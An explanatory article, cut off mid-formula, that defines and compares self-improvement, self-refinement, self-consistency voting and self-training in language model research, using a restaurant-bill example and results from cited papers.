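# Definitions of self-improvement and self-correction in language model research

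## What can change: an answer, a model or the software around it

In language model research, self-improvement and self-correction are processes in which a model's own output helps to produce a better answer or a better model. A language model is a program that continues text by producing likely next words, and with enough training it can answer questions, write code or solve mathematics problems. Researchers also call these processes self-training, self-consistency, self-refinement and self-reflection, among other names, and they do not use the names consistently. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that this vocabulary hides large differences. In their example, researchers use "self-improving" both for a model that rereads a draft and fixes an error and for a system that rewrites its own program code, although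 these are different kinds of process.

The claim that a model has improved itself can mean that the model is better, that it produced one better answer, or that the model is unchanged but the software around it is better. Telling these apart requires a few machine-learning terms.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a procedure that adjusts the weights again and again whenever the network makes mistakes on its examples. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a model mathematically as a function *p*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the weights. The function takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns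 a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and applies the function again.

Inference means running the trained model to get an answer, normally with θ fixed. The program usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs even though the model has not changed.

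Developers train language models in stages. The first, pre-training, uses enormous amounts of text and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe it as a slight adjustment of the weights that needs little computation compared with pre-training. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses scores instead of examples to copy. The model produces an output, the output receives a score, and the procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

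A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube", while a model with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Training can teach a model to reason this way, but writing the reasoning during inference does not change the model's weights.

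An evaluator is whatever scores an output as better or worse. It can be a person, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, a second model or the model itself. Chen and colleagues call an evaluator a "verifier" if it has a guarantee of soundness, as a proof checker does, and a "judge" if it does not. They include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because "better" has no meaning until something defines it, and they attribute the field's characteristic failures to this dependence on an evaluator. For example, when a model grades its own arithmetic, whatever led it to a wrong sum can also lead it to give that sum a high score.

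### A new model or a new response

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey of models that handle images or video as well as text, separate two of the processes with a pair of formulas. The first is for self-improvement:

*m*<sub>1</sub> = *I*(*m*<sub>0</sub>, *D*)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the model at the start and *m*<sub>1</sub> the model at the end. *D* is a dataset that the model itself has helped to collect and organise, and *I* is the operation of training *m*<sub>0</sub> on *D*. What comes out is a model with different weights. The second formula is for self-refinement:

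*r*<sub>1</sub> = *R*(*r*<sub>0</sub>, *c*)

Here *r*<sub>0</sub> is the model's first response to a request, *c* is the context that guides the revision, *R* is the revision operation, and *r*<sub>1</sub> is the new response. The results don't include a model, because revision leaves the model that wrote *r*<sub>0</sub> unchanged.

The formulas usefully distinguish a changed model from a changed answer, but neither includes an evaluator, so the notation doesn't guarantee that *m*<sub>1</sub> is better than *m*<sub>0</sub> or that *r*<sub>1</sub> is better than *r*<sub>0</sub>. The symbol *c* could stand for the model's own criticism of its draft, a user's complaint or the error message from a crashed program. Researchers who argue about whether models can correct themselves are often arguing about which of these to allow.

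Deng and colleagues adopt this distinction for their own survey and do not expect it to hold everywhere. They list self-evolution, self-training, self-consistency, self-correction, self-reflection and self-refinement as terms close to self-improvement. They remark that the boundaries between these terms are blurring, and think the words may become more interchangeable, with their meaning depending heavily on context. For example, they note that self-refinement is also called "inference-time self-improvement", although it does not change a model's weights and they reserve "self-improvement" for processes that do.

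### The agent scaffold

Many current systems surround the model with other software, which can also change. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. An agent is a system of this kind that pursues a goal over many steps. When the model writes a request for a literature search, for example, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

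The prompts, tools, memory and code that make this possible are the agent scaffold. Many authors say "harness" instead, and *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that update both their software and their weights, treats the two words as equivalent. Liu reports the most popular definition as an equation, agent = model + harness, and quotes V. Trivedy of the software company LangChain, "If you're not the model, you're the harness". Liu concedes that the equation relies on two undefined terms. It still clearly separates work on the model, which updates θ, from work on the harness, which leaves θ unchanged. A better scaffold can still raise performance a great deal, because the output of *p*<sub>θ</sub> depends on the input as well as on θ, and the scaffold determines what the input contains.

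In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the evaluator fixed and let only the harness change, from a minimal first version *h*<sub>0</sub> to *h*<sub>1</sub> and so on. In each round, the agent attempted a set of tasks, and the system sorted its failures into recurring patterns. The same model then proposed small edits to the harness, each aimed at one pattern. The system kept an edit only if it raised the pass rate on at least one of two groups of tasks and lowered it on neither. When proposing edits, the model saw evidence of failures from one group but not the records of its attempts at the other, "held-out" group. On Terminal-Bench-2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the pass rate on the held-out group rose for all three models in the study: from 40.5% to 61.9% for MiniMax M2.5, from 42.9% to 57.1% for GLM-5, and from 23.8% to 38.1% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

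These figures probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because the held-out scores helped decide which edits were kept. A third group of tasks, not used in the selection, would be a cleaner test. Even so, gains of 14 to 21 percentage points with frozen weights suggest that the scaffold matters considerably. No self-improvement took place under Deng and colleagues' definition, because *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the same model. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an agent that improves its own harness, which is equally accurate.

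How long a change lasts depends on what is changed. According to Chen and colleagues, a refined answer disappears when the episode ends, changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely, and the effects of a training phase persist in the weights. They add an intermediate case, test-time training, in which a system updates its weights during use to suit the current query or session, and the updates last for the session. Inference normally leaves the weights unchanged, and this exception is one reason the survey uses the term "deployment time" instead of the more common "inference time".

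A lasting change to the scaffold can lose its value when the model is replaced, because the new model may not have the problem that the change addressed. Liu observes that a step-by-step instruction written for a weak model may be unnecessary for a stronger one, and that Pharos, a theorem-proving agent, dropped several components of its predecessor Danus for this reason. Scaffold edits can also be specific to one model. In the *Self-Harness* experiment, the edits for MiniMax M2.5 made the agent create required output files earlier, while those for GLM-5 mainly helped it preserve its settings from one command to the next.

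### One restaurant bill, four operations

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem that illustrates the differences. Stefan and his family order a $10 appetizer and four main courses at $20 each, and they tip 20% of the total. How much do they spend? The food costs $90 and the tip is $18, so the right answer is $108. Three samples from the model gave $108, $96 and $108. The solution that gave $96 left out the appetizer and added a 20% tip of $16 to the $80 for the main courses.

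Researchers could do at least four things with these samples. Huang and colleagues did the voting and the training. The bill is an invented example to illustrate the rewriting and the note.

| Operation | Usual term | What changes | What is different when a new bill arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program counts the answers and returns $108 | Self-consistency | Which answer the user sees | Nothing |
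| The model rewrites the $96 solution | Self-refinement, or self-correction when the aim is to remove an error | One answer | Nothing |
| Developers fine-tune the model on the two $108 solutions | Self-training | The weights | The model |
| The model writes a note about the slip and the software saves it | Self-reflection, with stored memory | The agent scaffold | The text that the model reads first |

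Voting does not require judging any of the solutions. A short program extracts the final number from each, counts two votes for $108 and one for $96, and returns $108. Voting does not fit *r*<sub>1</sub> = *R*(*r*<sub>0</sub>, *c*) very well, because the program revises nothing and returns an answer that was already among the samples. Xiao and Zhu class the method as a way of selecting from a pool of outputs. The most frequent answer is not necessarily correct. If two of the three samples had left out the appetizer, the program would have returned $96.

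Xiao and Zhu describe rewriting in three steps: the model makes a prediction, something supplies feedback on it, and the model uses that feedback to revise its answer. Here *r*<sub>0</sub> is the $96 solution. The feedback, which belongs to *c*, might be that the total omits the appetizer, and *r*<sub>1</sub> would then be a solution that reaches $108. If the model noticed the omission on rereading, with no help, the process is intrinsic self-correction. If a person pointed it out, some authors would still call the result self-correction and others would not. An experimenter might also use the answer key to decide which solutions to send back for revision. The model then benefits from an oracle label, meaning a known correct answer, and a success is weak evidence that it can find its own mistakes. Without the label, nothing marks the $96 solution as the one that needs work, and a model that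 revises all three solutions may spoil a correct one.

For training, Huang and colleagues kept the first and third solutions with all their steps, discarded the second, and fine-tuned the model to produce text like the ones they kept. The $108 acts as a pseudo-label, a training target that comes from the model's own vote instead of an answer key. Training on a single bill would hardly change the weights of a large model, so they used whole sets of questions and sampled 32 solutions for each. In the notation of Deng and colleagues, the winning solutions make up *D* and the fine-tuned model is *m*<sub>1</sub>. A wrong vote does more harm here than in plain self-consistency, where a mistaken $96 spoils one reply. Training on the $96 solution would reinforce the habit of leaving out the appetizer, which could carry over to later bills. The terminology overlaps even within this one paper, where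 Huang and colleagues use "self-improve" in the title, select answers by self-consistency, and call the solutions they keep "self-training data".

The note is the hardest of the four to classify. Suppose the model reviews the $96 solution and writes a note that it should add up every item before working out the tip. The software saves the note in a file and shows it to the model with each new bill. Reflexion, a 2023 method that Zhang and colleagues describe as storing verbal feedback for later attempts, works this way. The weights stay the same, and deleting the file undoes the change. Deng and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not treat skills stored in memory as analogous to a change of weights, which rules out their first formula. Their second formula does not quite fit either, because it revises an existing response, and the model reads the note before it has responded to the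 new bill. Liu, Chen and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all count memory as part of the harness, which would make the note a change to the scaffold. *SIA* defines the scaffold more narrowly, as the parts of an agent that are fixed code and not model output, which excludes a note the model wrote.

A lesson can also move from an answer or the surrounding software into the model. Deng and colleagues note that refined responses may later become training data, and Liu makes a similar point about the records of an agent's work inside a good harness. If the model solves a hundred new bills correctly with the note in its context, and a developer then fine-tunes it on those solutions, the weights may come to encode the remark about the appetizer, making the file unnecessary.

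## Self-consistency: voting over a model's own answers

The vote on the restaurant bill is self-consistency in the term's original sense. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it as a way to get more accurate answers from a model without further training. The software samples many chains of thought for one question, discards the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer:

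*â* = arg max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 1(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*)

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the final answer of sample *i*, and 1(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*) equals 1 if that answer is *a* and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for *a*, and arg max picks the answer with the highest count. Researchers usually call this a majority vote, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer.

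Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem often has several routes to its one correct answer, while faulty lines of reasoning are less likely to agree. Because the method counts matching answers, it suits questions whose answers a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. In their best-known result, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, when it answered once and always took the most probable next token. With a vote over 40 samples, it solved 74.4%. Current models solve most such problems at the first attempt, so voting has less room to improve their scores.

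Some later methods use the vote as a reward during testing, which changes the weights, as training on majority answers does.

### When more votes help

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. The model is usually wrong, but the right answer is still its most likely one. In a second case, the right answer again has probability 0.4, but one wrong answer has probability 0.5 and another has 0.1. A single sample is equally accurate in both cases. The table gives the probability that a vote returns the right answer if the program breaks ties at random.

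| Number of samples | Six wrong answers at 0.1 each | One wrong answer at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 39% |
| 5 | 60% | 39% |
| 40 | 99% | 25% |

With still more samples, the middle column approaches 100% and the right-hand column approaches zero, because voting finds the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, explains that a vote can succeed even when the model is right only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are diverse. It also lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of the method, but the right-hand column contradicts this.

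The example also shows why agreement is weak evidence of truth. Over many samples, the winning answer gets about 40% of the votes in the case where it is right and about 50% in the case where it is wrong. Someone who saw only the vote counts would have slightly more confidence in the wrong answer. Agreement is good evidence only if the model's errors on that sort of question tend to be spread across different answers, and the votes alone aren't enough to establish that.

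Real models often behave like the right-hand column on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses. The counts of harmed questions also overstate the practical harm. A question that the model gets right once in twenty tries counts as harmed if voting reduces that chance to zero, even though the model was already too unreliable to use on that question.

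Voting often gave the wrong answer even when a model's answers mostly agreed. Bahuguna found that Llama-3-8B's most frequent answer was right only 28.6% of the time on the questions where its answers agreed most, a lower rate than on the questions where they agreed least. Larger models have a similar problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples and found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond cases where its agreement score exceeded 0.8. The exact figure is uncertain because students on a graduate course ran the tests separately and did not log model versions.

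One reason may be that reasoning makes a model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the smaller model on the MATH-500 benchmark, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. That makes voting less useful on questions where the model struggles, but reasoning also made such questions rarer. The share on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

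### Agreement across questions, wordings and layers

Researchers also use "self-consistency" to mean that a model's answers to related questions fit together, which can be measured without choosing an answer. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) defined two versions of this property. Hypothetical consistency means that a model can predict what it would output in some other context. Compositional consistency means that a model's final answer stays the same when the intermediate steps of a problem are replaced with the model's own answers to them. For example, if a model puts the food on a restaurant bill at $90, it should give the same total for the original problem as for "$90 plus a 20% tip". Several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 did poorly on both.

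*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer paraphrases of the same question consistently. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to write several paraphrases of each question, drawing the questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove any that had changed the meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the two questions had the same meaning. The researchers then gave every version to 13 models, with random sampling turned off so that only the wording could alter the answer. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but in the worst case, 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results, such as a right answer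 to one version and a wrong answer to another.

This experiment shows how a model can be consistent in one sense but not the other. With random sampling off, a model always gives the same answer to the same text, so a vote over repeated runs would be unanimous, but the answer may still change when someone rewords the question. This case is somewhat artificial because self-consistency voting relies on random sampling, but the mismatch also occurs with sampling on. As Althoubi reports, Ding reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and saw the accuracy of the majority answer fall from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement had come from an option's position in the list and had little to do with its content.

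The reverse is also possible. If the model with six scattered wrong answers had the same probabilities for every wording of the question, two samples would agree only 22% of the time, but a vote over 40 samples would almost always return the same answer whatever the wording.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to the inside of the model in their survey, *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*. In a small demonstration, they asked Llama3-8B-Instruct to count the full stops in a short string of punctuation. When the model reasoned in writing, four of five samples gave the answer 3. When they looked at the tokens it chose under five decoding methods, four of the five were 4. They then switched off all but one of the attention heads (the components that combine information from different parts of the text) in a layer, and repeated this for six choices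 of head. The most probable answer was 0 for the two earliest heads and 4 for the three latest. A single question proves little about models in general, but a vote over the written answers would have missed this disagreement.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared how well repeated sampling, paraphrasing and a measure of their own predict whether a model's answer is right. For their measure, they put an irrelevant sentence before the question and checked how far the model's answers shifted. For instance, they put a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before a question about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 16 models, the scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, were 0.79 for repeated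 sampling, 0.77 for paraphrasing and 0.82 for the added sentence. On high-school statistics they were only 0.58, 0.55 and 0.60. Changing the context seems to help a little, but on some subjects none of the three measures is much use.

### Voting, self-correction and debate

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines self-correction as refining a model's responses with a language model during inference. It excludes voting because voting doesn't revise any response. It adds that voting assumes the model produces the right answer with reasonable probability, whereas a successful revision could in principle reach an answer that no sample contained. Liang and colleagues instead group voting and revision together as "self-feedback", treating the comparison of samples as self-evaluation and the choice of a winner as an update to the response.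 Kamoi and colleagues' distinction is more useful for testing whether models can find and fix their errors, because a vote can raise accuracy without the model detecting any mistakes.

Voting is also a recommended baseline for self-correction. Self-correction uses several model calls per question, so a fair test should compare it with a simple vote over the same number of calls. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and then answer again. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 and the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems.

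| Method | Responses per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7% |
| Voting | 3 | 82.5% |
| Debate, one round | 6 | 83.2% |
| Voting | 6 | 85.3% |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0% |
| Voting | 9 | 88.2% |

Debate scores higher than a single answer and slightly higher than a vote among three. But when both methods use nine responses, voting scores more than five points higher than debate. Matching the number of responses, if anything, favors debate, because copies of the model that read each other's answers process more text per response.

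Huang, Chen and colleagues concluded that debate is better understood as a form of consistency than as critique. On their account, both methods settle on one answer from several, and the difference is whether the model chooses that answer or a vote count determines it. This explains why debate beats a single answer, but not why it does worse than counting. One plausible reason is that the model's copies stop being independent once they read each other's work, so a persuasive mistake can spread. The result comes from an old model on one easy benchmark, so debate may still help elsewhere. But it does show that beating a single answer is not enough to establish that models corrected each other.

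### Weighting votes by confidence

The vote can also give more weight to samples in which the model is more confident. If two solutions to the restaurant bill give $96 with confidence 0.3 each and one gives $108 with confidence 0.8, a plain vote returns $96 and a weighted vote returns $108. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2022, weighting each solution by the probability the model gave it, and found no benefit because the probabilities were too similar to make much difference. The weighted vote scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote.

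Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, got better results by asking the model, after each solution, whether that solution was correct. They took the probability of a "yes" as the confidence *c*<sub>*i*</sub> and turned it into a weight:

*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*c*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*)

The setting *T* controls how much small differences in confidence count. A very large *T* makes all the weights equal, as in a plain vote, and a very small one gives nearly all the weight to the most confident sample. Across nine models and four benchmarks, plain voting needed 18.6 samples on average to match a weighted vote over 10. With the same number of samples, weighted voting was only about 1% more accurate in relative terms. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question 62%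 of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

Althoubi, however, tested 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model, with eight samples per question, and found that no form of weighting significantly beat the plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. These tests used different models from those of Taubenfeld and colleagues, and mostly different confidence signals, so they don't refute the benefit Taubenfeld and colleagues found, but they suggest that it doesn't transfer easily to other settings. Training may also matter. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two training methods that gave nearly the same accuracy on single samples, but only the one that rewarded informative confidence scores gave large gains from weighting.

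Discarding samples has a stronger effect than weighting them. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew 512 solutions per problem, kept the 10% with the highest confidence near the end of the reasoning, and took a weighted vote among those. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 97.0% to 99.9%, but lowered it on another competition, HMMT 2025, from 92.9% to 88.9%. Weighting all 512 solutions by their average confidence barely changed the results, which fits Althoubi's finding. Fu and colleagues warn that relying on very few solutions is risky if the model is biased. The loss on HMMT may be an example, because the filter also keeps wrong solutions when the model is confident in them.

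### Where voting stops helping

Easy questions leave little room for improvement. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of the MATH-500 problems tested in one attempt and 99.6% with 15 samples, at about 15 times the cost. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4% from 20 samples on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly with more than 15 samples. Loo used a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so that model may have caused the decline, rather than the extra samples.

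On hard questions, the right answer may not be among a model's responses. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three reasoning models 150 competition problems and took a vote over 16 responses to each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect selection method would have failed on the rest.

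Ma and Zhang then generated eight more responses and replaced the original answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed anything, and never did when seven of the eight had to agree. Having the model write programs and then running them worked better. When six of the eight had to agree, the programs fixed 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. Ma and Zhang caution that a program can run successfully and still solve the wrong problem, and that their experiment does not show that running the code caused the improvement. Responses from a stronger model also corrected some of the weakest model's mistakes, but a vote over the stronger model's eight responses alone was more accurate than the combination.

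## Self-training: learning from the model's own outputs

Unlike voting, self-training updates the model's weights. The term is older than language models. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) cites successful uses from as early as 1965 and describes how the same process can make a model steadily worse.

### Classical self-training and pseudo-labels

In its classical form, self-training suits tasks with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a million that nobody has marked. A developer could then:

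1. Train a classifier (a program that assigns items to categories) on the 1,000 marked emails.
2. Run the classifier on the unmarked emails, and record its label for each one and the probability it gives that label.
3. Keep the labels with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.95, and treat them as correct. These are the pseudo-labels.
4. Retrain the classifier on the marked and pseudo-labelled emails together.
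5. Repeat from step 2 with the new classifier, until accuracy on a separate set of marked emails stops rising.

A classifier can learn from its own guesses because an email contains more than the words that determined its label. If the classifier recognises spam by the word "lottery", the emails it labels confidently will also contain other phrases common in spam, such as "wire transfer". After retraining, it can catch spam that mentions only a wire transfer. Errors spread the same way. The threshold removes doubtful guesses, but the classifier may still confidently label a news report about a lottery winner as spam. Retraining on that label makes it more likely to mistake other news reports for spam.

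Self-supervised learning differs from self-training in that its targets come from the data, not from the model's predictions. Pre-training a language model is self-supervised because the target is the next word of an existing text. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that such a target does not depend on the model's internal state. In self-training, the target does depend on the model, so a worse model produces worse targets. Researchers don't always distinguish the two terms. *Co-rewarding* (2025), for example, calls its method self-supervised, although it trains on answers that the model chose by voting.

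In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a different and usually larger teacher model. The student often learns to match all the probabilities the teacher gives, while self-training usually keeps only the most probable label. In "Large Language Models Can Self-Improve", Huang and colleagues used solutions written by PaLM-540B for both methods. Fine-tuning PaLM-540B on these solutions was self-training, and fine-tuning smaller PaLM models on them was distillation. The 62-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 29.7% to 57.4%, slightly above the 56.5% that PaLM-540B scored before self-training.

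### Fine-tuning on majority answers

Huang and colleagues took questions from six datasets, covering arithmetic, common sense and whether one sentence follows from another, and did not use the correct answers. PaLM-540B generated 32 solutions to each question, and they filtered these by majority vote, keeping the solutions that reached the most common answer. They set no confidence threshold, but questions with less agreement counted for less because they supplied fewer training examples. A question on which eight solutions agreed supplied eight examples, compared with 30 for a question on which 30 agreed. On the GSM8K training questions, answers with more agreement were also more often correct.

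Each solution went into the training data in four formats, giving up to 128 examples per question. Two formats put worked examples before the question and two did not. In each pair, one format had the model produce the full reasoning and the other only the final answer. The mixture was meant to stop the model from depending on one style of prompt. The formats with reasoning mattered most. Without them, chain-of-thought accuracy on GSM8K was 61.6%, compared with 73.5% for the full mixture.

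The paper's best-known result is a rise from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K. Both figures come from voting, and the gain for single answers was larger:

| How the model answered | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Once, with no written reasoning | 17.9% | 32.2% |
| Once, after a chain of thought | 56.5% | 73.5% |
| By a vote over many chains of thought | 74.4% | 82.1% |

After training, a single answer from the model was almost as accurate as a vote among its answers had been before. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the model learning to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. But this doesn't explain why the accuracy of voting also rose by 7.7 points. Huang and colleagues used more random sampling for the trained model, whose answers had probably become less varied. That difference is unlikely to account for the whole gain,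 because the trained model needed only five samples to beat a 32-sample vote by the original.

The training also helped on other tests. Using a single chain of thought per question, a model trained on questions from all six datasets improved from 35.8% to 39.0% on AQUA, a set of algebra problems, and from 75.3% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions.

People still supplied the questions and a few worked examples. When Huang and colleagues gave the model only ten real GSM8K questions and had it generate the rest, it scored 66.2% with a single chain of thought and 78.1% with a vote. Both scores were higher than the original model's but lower than those from training on real questions.

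### STaR and the answer key

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) also trains a model on its own solutions but uses an answer key to choose them. The model writes a chain of thought for each question, a program keeps those that reach the correct answer, and developers fine-tune the model on them and repeat the cycle. When the model gets a question wrong, developers give it the correct answer as a hint and prompt it for reasoning that leads to that answer. The hint helps because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, a model can write a plausible explanation for an answer it could not find unaided.

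If $96 had been the most common answer to the restaurant bill problem, Huang and colleagues' filter would have kept the wrong solutions, while STaR would still have used only solutions that reached the correct answer, $108.

Authors disagree about how much outside help a method can use and still be called "self-training" or "self-improvement". Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, call STaR an early form of self-training because the model writes the reasoning it trains on. Huang and colleagues emphasise that their method, unlike STaR, needs no correct answers. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as a process that runs without continuing human annotation and repeats, with each round building on the last. They explicitly allow outside teachers and verifiers.

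STaR meets both conditions, since people write the answer key once and the cycle then runs automatically. Huang and colleagues' main experiment arguably fails the second, because it trained the model only once. Under a definition that ruled out any outside information about correctness, their experiment would qualify and STaR would not. It is clearer to state where each part of the training data comes from. In STaR, the model supplies the reasoning and people supply the answers, so the answers are not pseudo-labels.

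Filtering by an answer key can also keep bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. To filter more strictly, Lee and colleagues developed CREST. They had Llama 3 8B write 16 chains of thought for each multiple-choice question, then used each chain to answer follow-up questions about whether each option was correct. CREST drops chains that lead to too many wrong follow-up answers and trains the model to prefer the more reliable ones. On ReClor, a set of logic questions from admissions tests, accuracy was 58.6% with STaR and 69.5% with CREST. About half of the difference probably came from using more chains, since a method that kept every chain with a correct answer scored 64.4%.

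Fine-tuning directly on the correct answers, with no reasoning, did better still on ReClor, at 77.4%. On a set of school science questions, CREST was slightly ahead, at 81.9% against 80.8%. Training on a model's own reasoning is evidently not always better than training on the correct answers used to filter that reasoning.

### Which part the model supplies

Self-rewarding, self-play and self-distillation can be distinguished by what the model contributes. In self-rewarding training, the model scores its own responses, an idea Chen and colleagues trace to the method Self-Rewarding Language Models. Because the same model writes and scores the responses, each round of training can change how it does both.

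In self-play, the model supplies its own problems or opponents. SPIN trains a model against its previous version. Chen and colleagues note that this provably converges to the distribution of the training data, so the dataset limits how much the model can improve. Zero-data self-play removes the dataset of problems. In R-Zero, a "Challenger" writes problems and a "Solver" attempts them, both starting from the same base model. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver is about 50% confident, which favours problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. The Solver is rewarded for matching its own majority answer. Absolute Zero instead checks answers by running code. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the base model has already learned from a large amount of human text.

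In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. The teacher and student have the same weights, so the teacher is not a more capable model, but it also receives extra information, such as a reference solution. In the on-policy version, the student trains on its own attempts instead of text from the teacher, and training moves its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. On the restaurant bill, the student might be about to take 20% of $80, while the teacher, given a solution that includes the appetizer, would assign a higher probability to $90. The on-policy version appeared in 2026, and Chen and colleagues already count dozens of papers on it.

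| Method | Questions | Answers | Scores or teacher signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical self-training | Outside | Model | Model's confidence |
| Huang and colleagues' method | Outside | Model | Vote over the model's answers |
| STaR | Outside | Model | Answer key |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Outside or model | Model | Model's judgement |
| SPIN | Outside | Dataset and the model's previous version | Preference for the dataset's answers |
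| R-Zero (zero-data self-play) | Model | Model | Vote over the model's answers |
| Absolute Zero (zero-data self-play) | Model | Model | Running code |
| On-policy self-distillation | Outside | Model | Same model with extra information |

Published names do not always match these definitions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists STaR under self-play, on the grounds that the model both generates and verifies, although STaR checks the model's answers against an answer key. Under the definitions here, Chen and colleagues' "embarrassingly simple self-distillation" is self-training without a filter, because it fine-tunes a model on programs sampled from that same model, with no teacher and no check on the programs.

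In self-distillation, the extra information given to the teacher can cause the student to learn the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues report one analysis in which teacher and student differed mostly in style. A teacher that can see the solution writes shorter, more direct text, and the student learned this brevity more than the reasoning, which sometimes made training unstable.

### How training reinforces errors

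When a model scores its own outputs, training can reinforce a common mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens. If a wrong answer gets the most votes among the model's sampled solutions, training rewards the solutions that reached it and gives no reward to the correct ones. The wrong answer then becomes more likely in the next set of samples and wins by a larger margin.

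He and colleagues give a formula for this process. If *p* is the probability of the majority answer, then its probability after an ideal update is:

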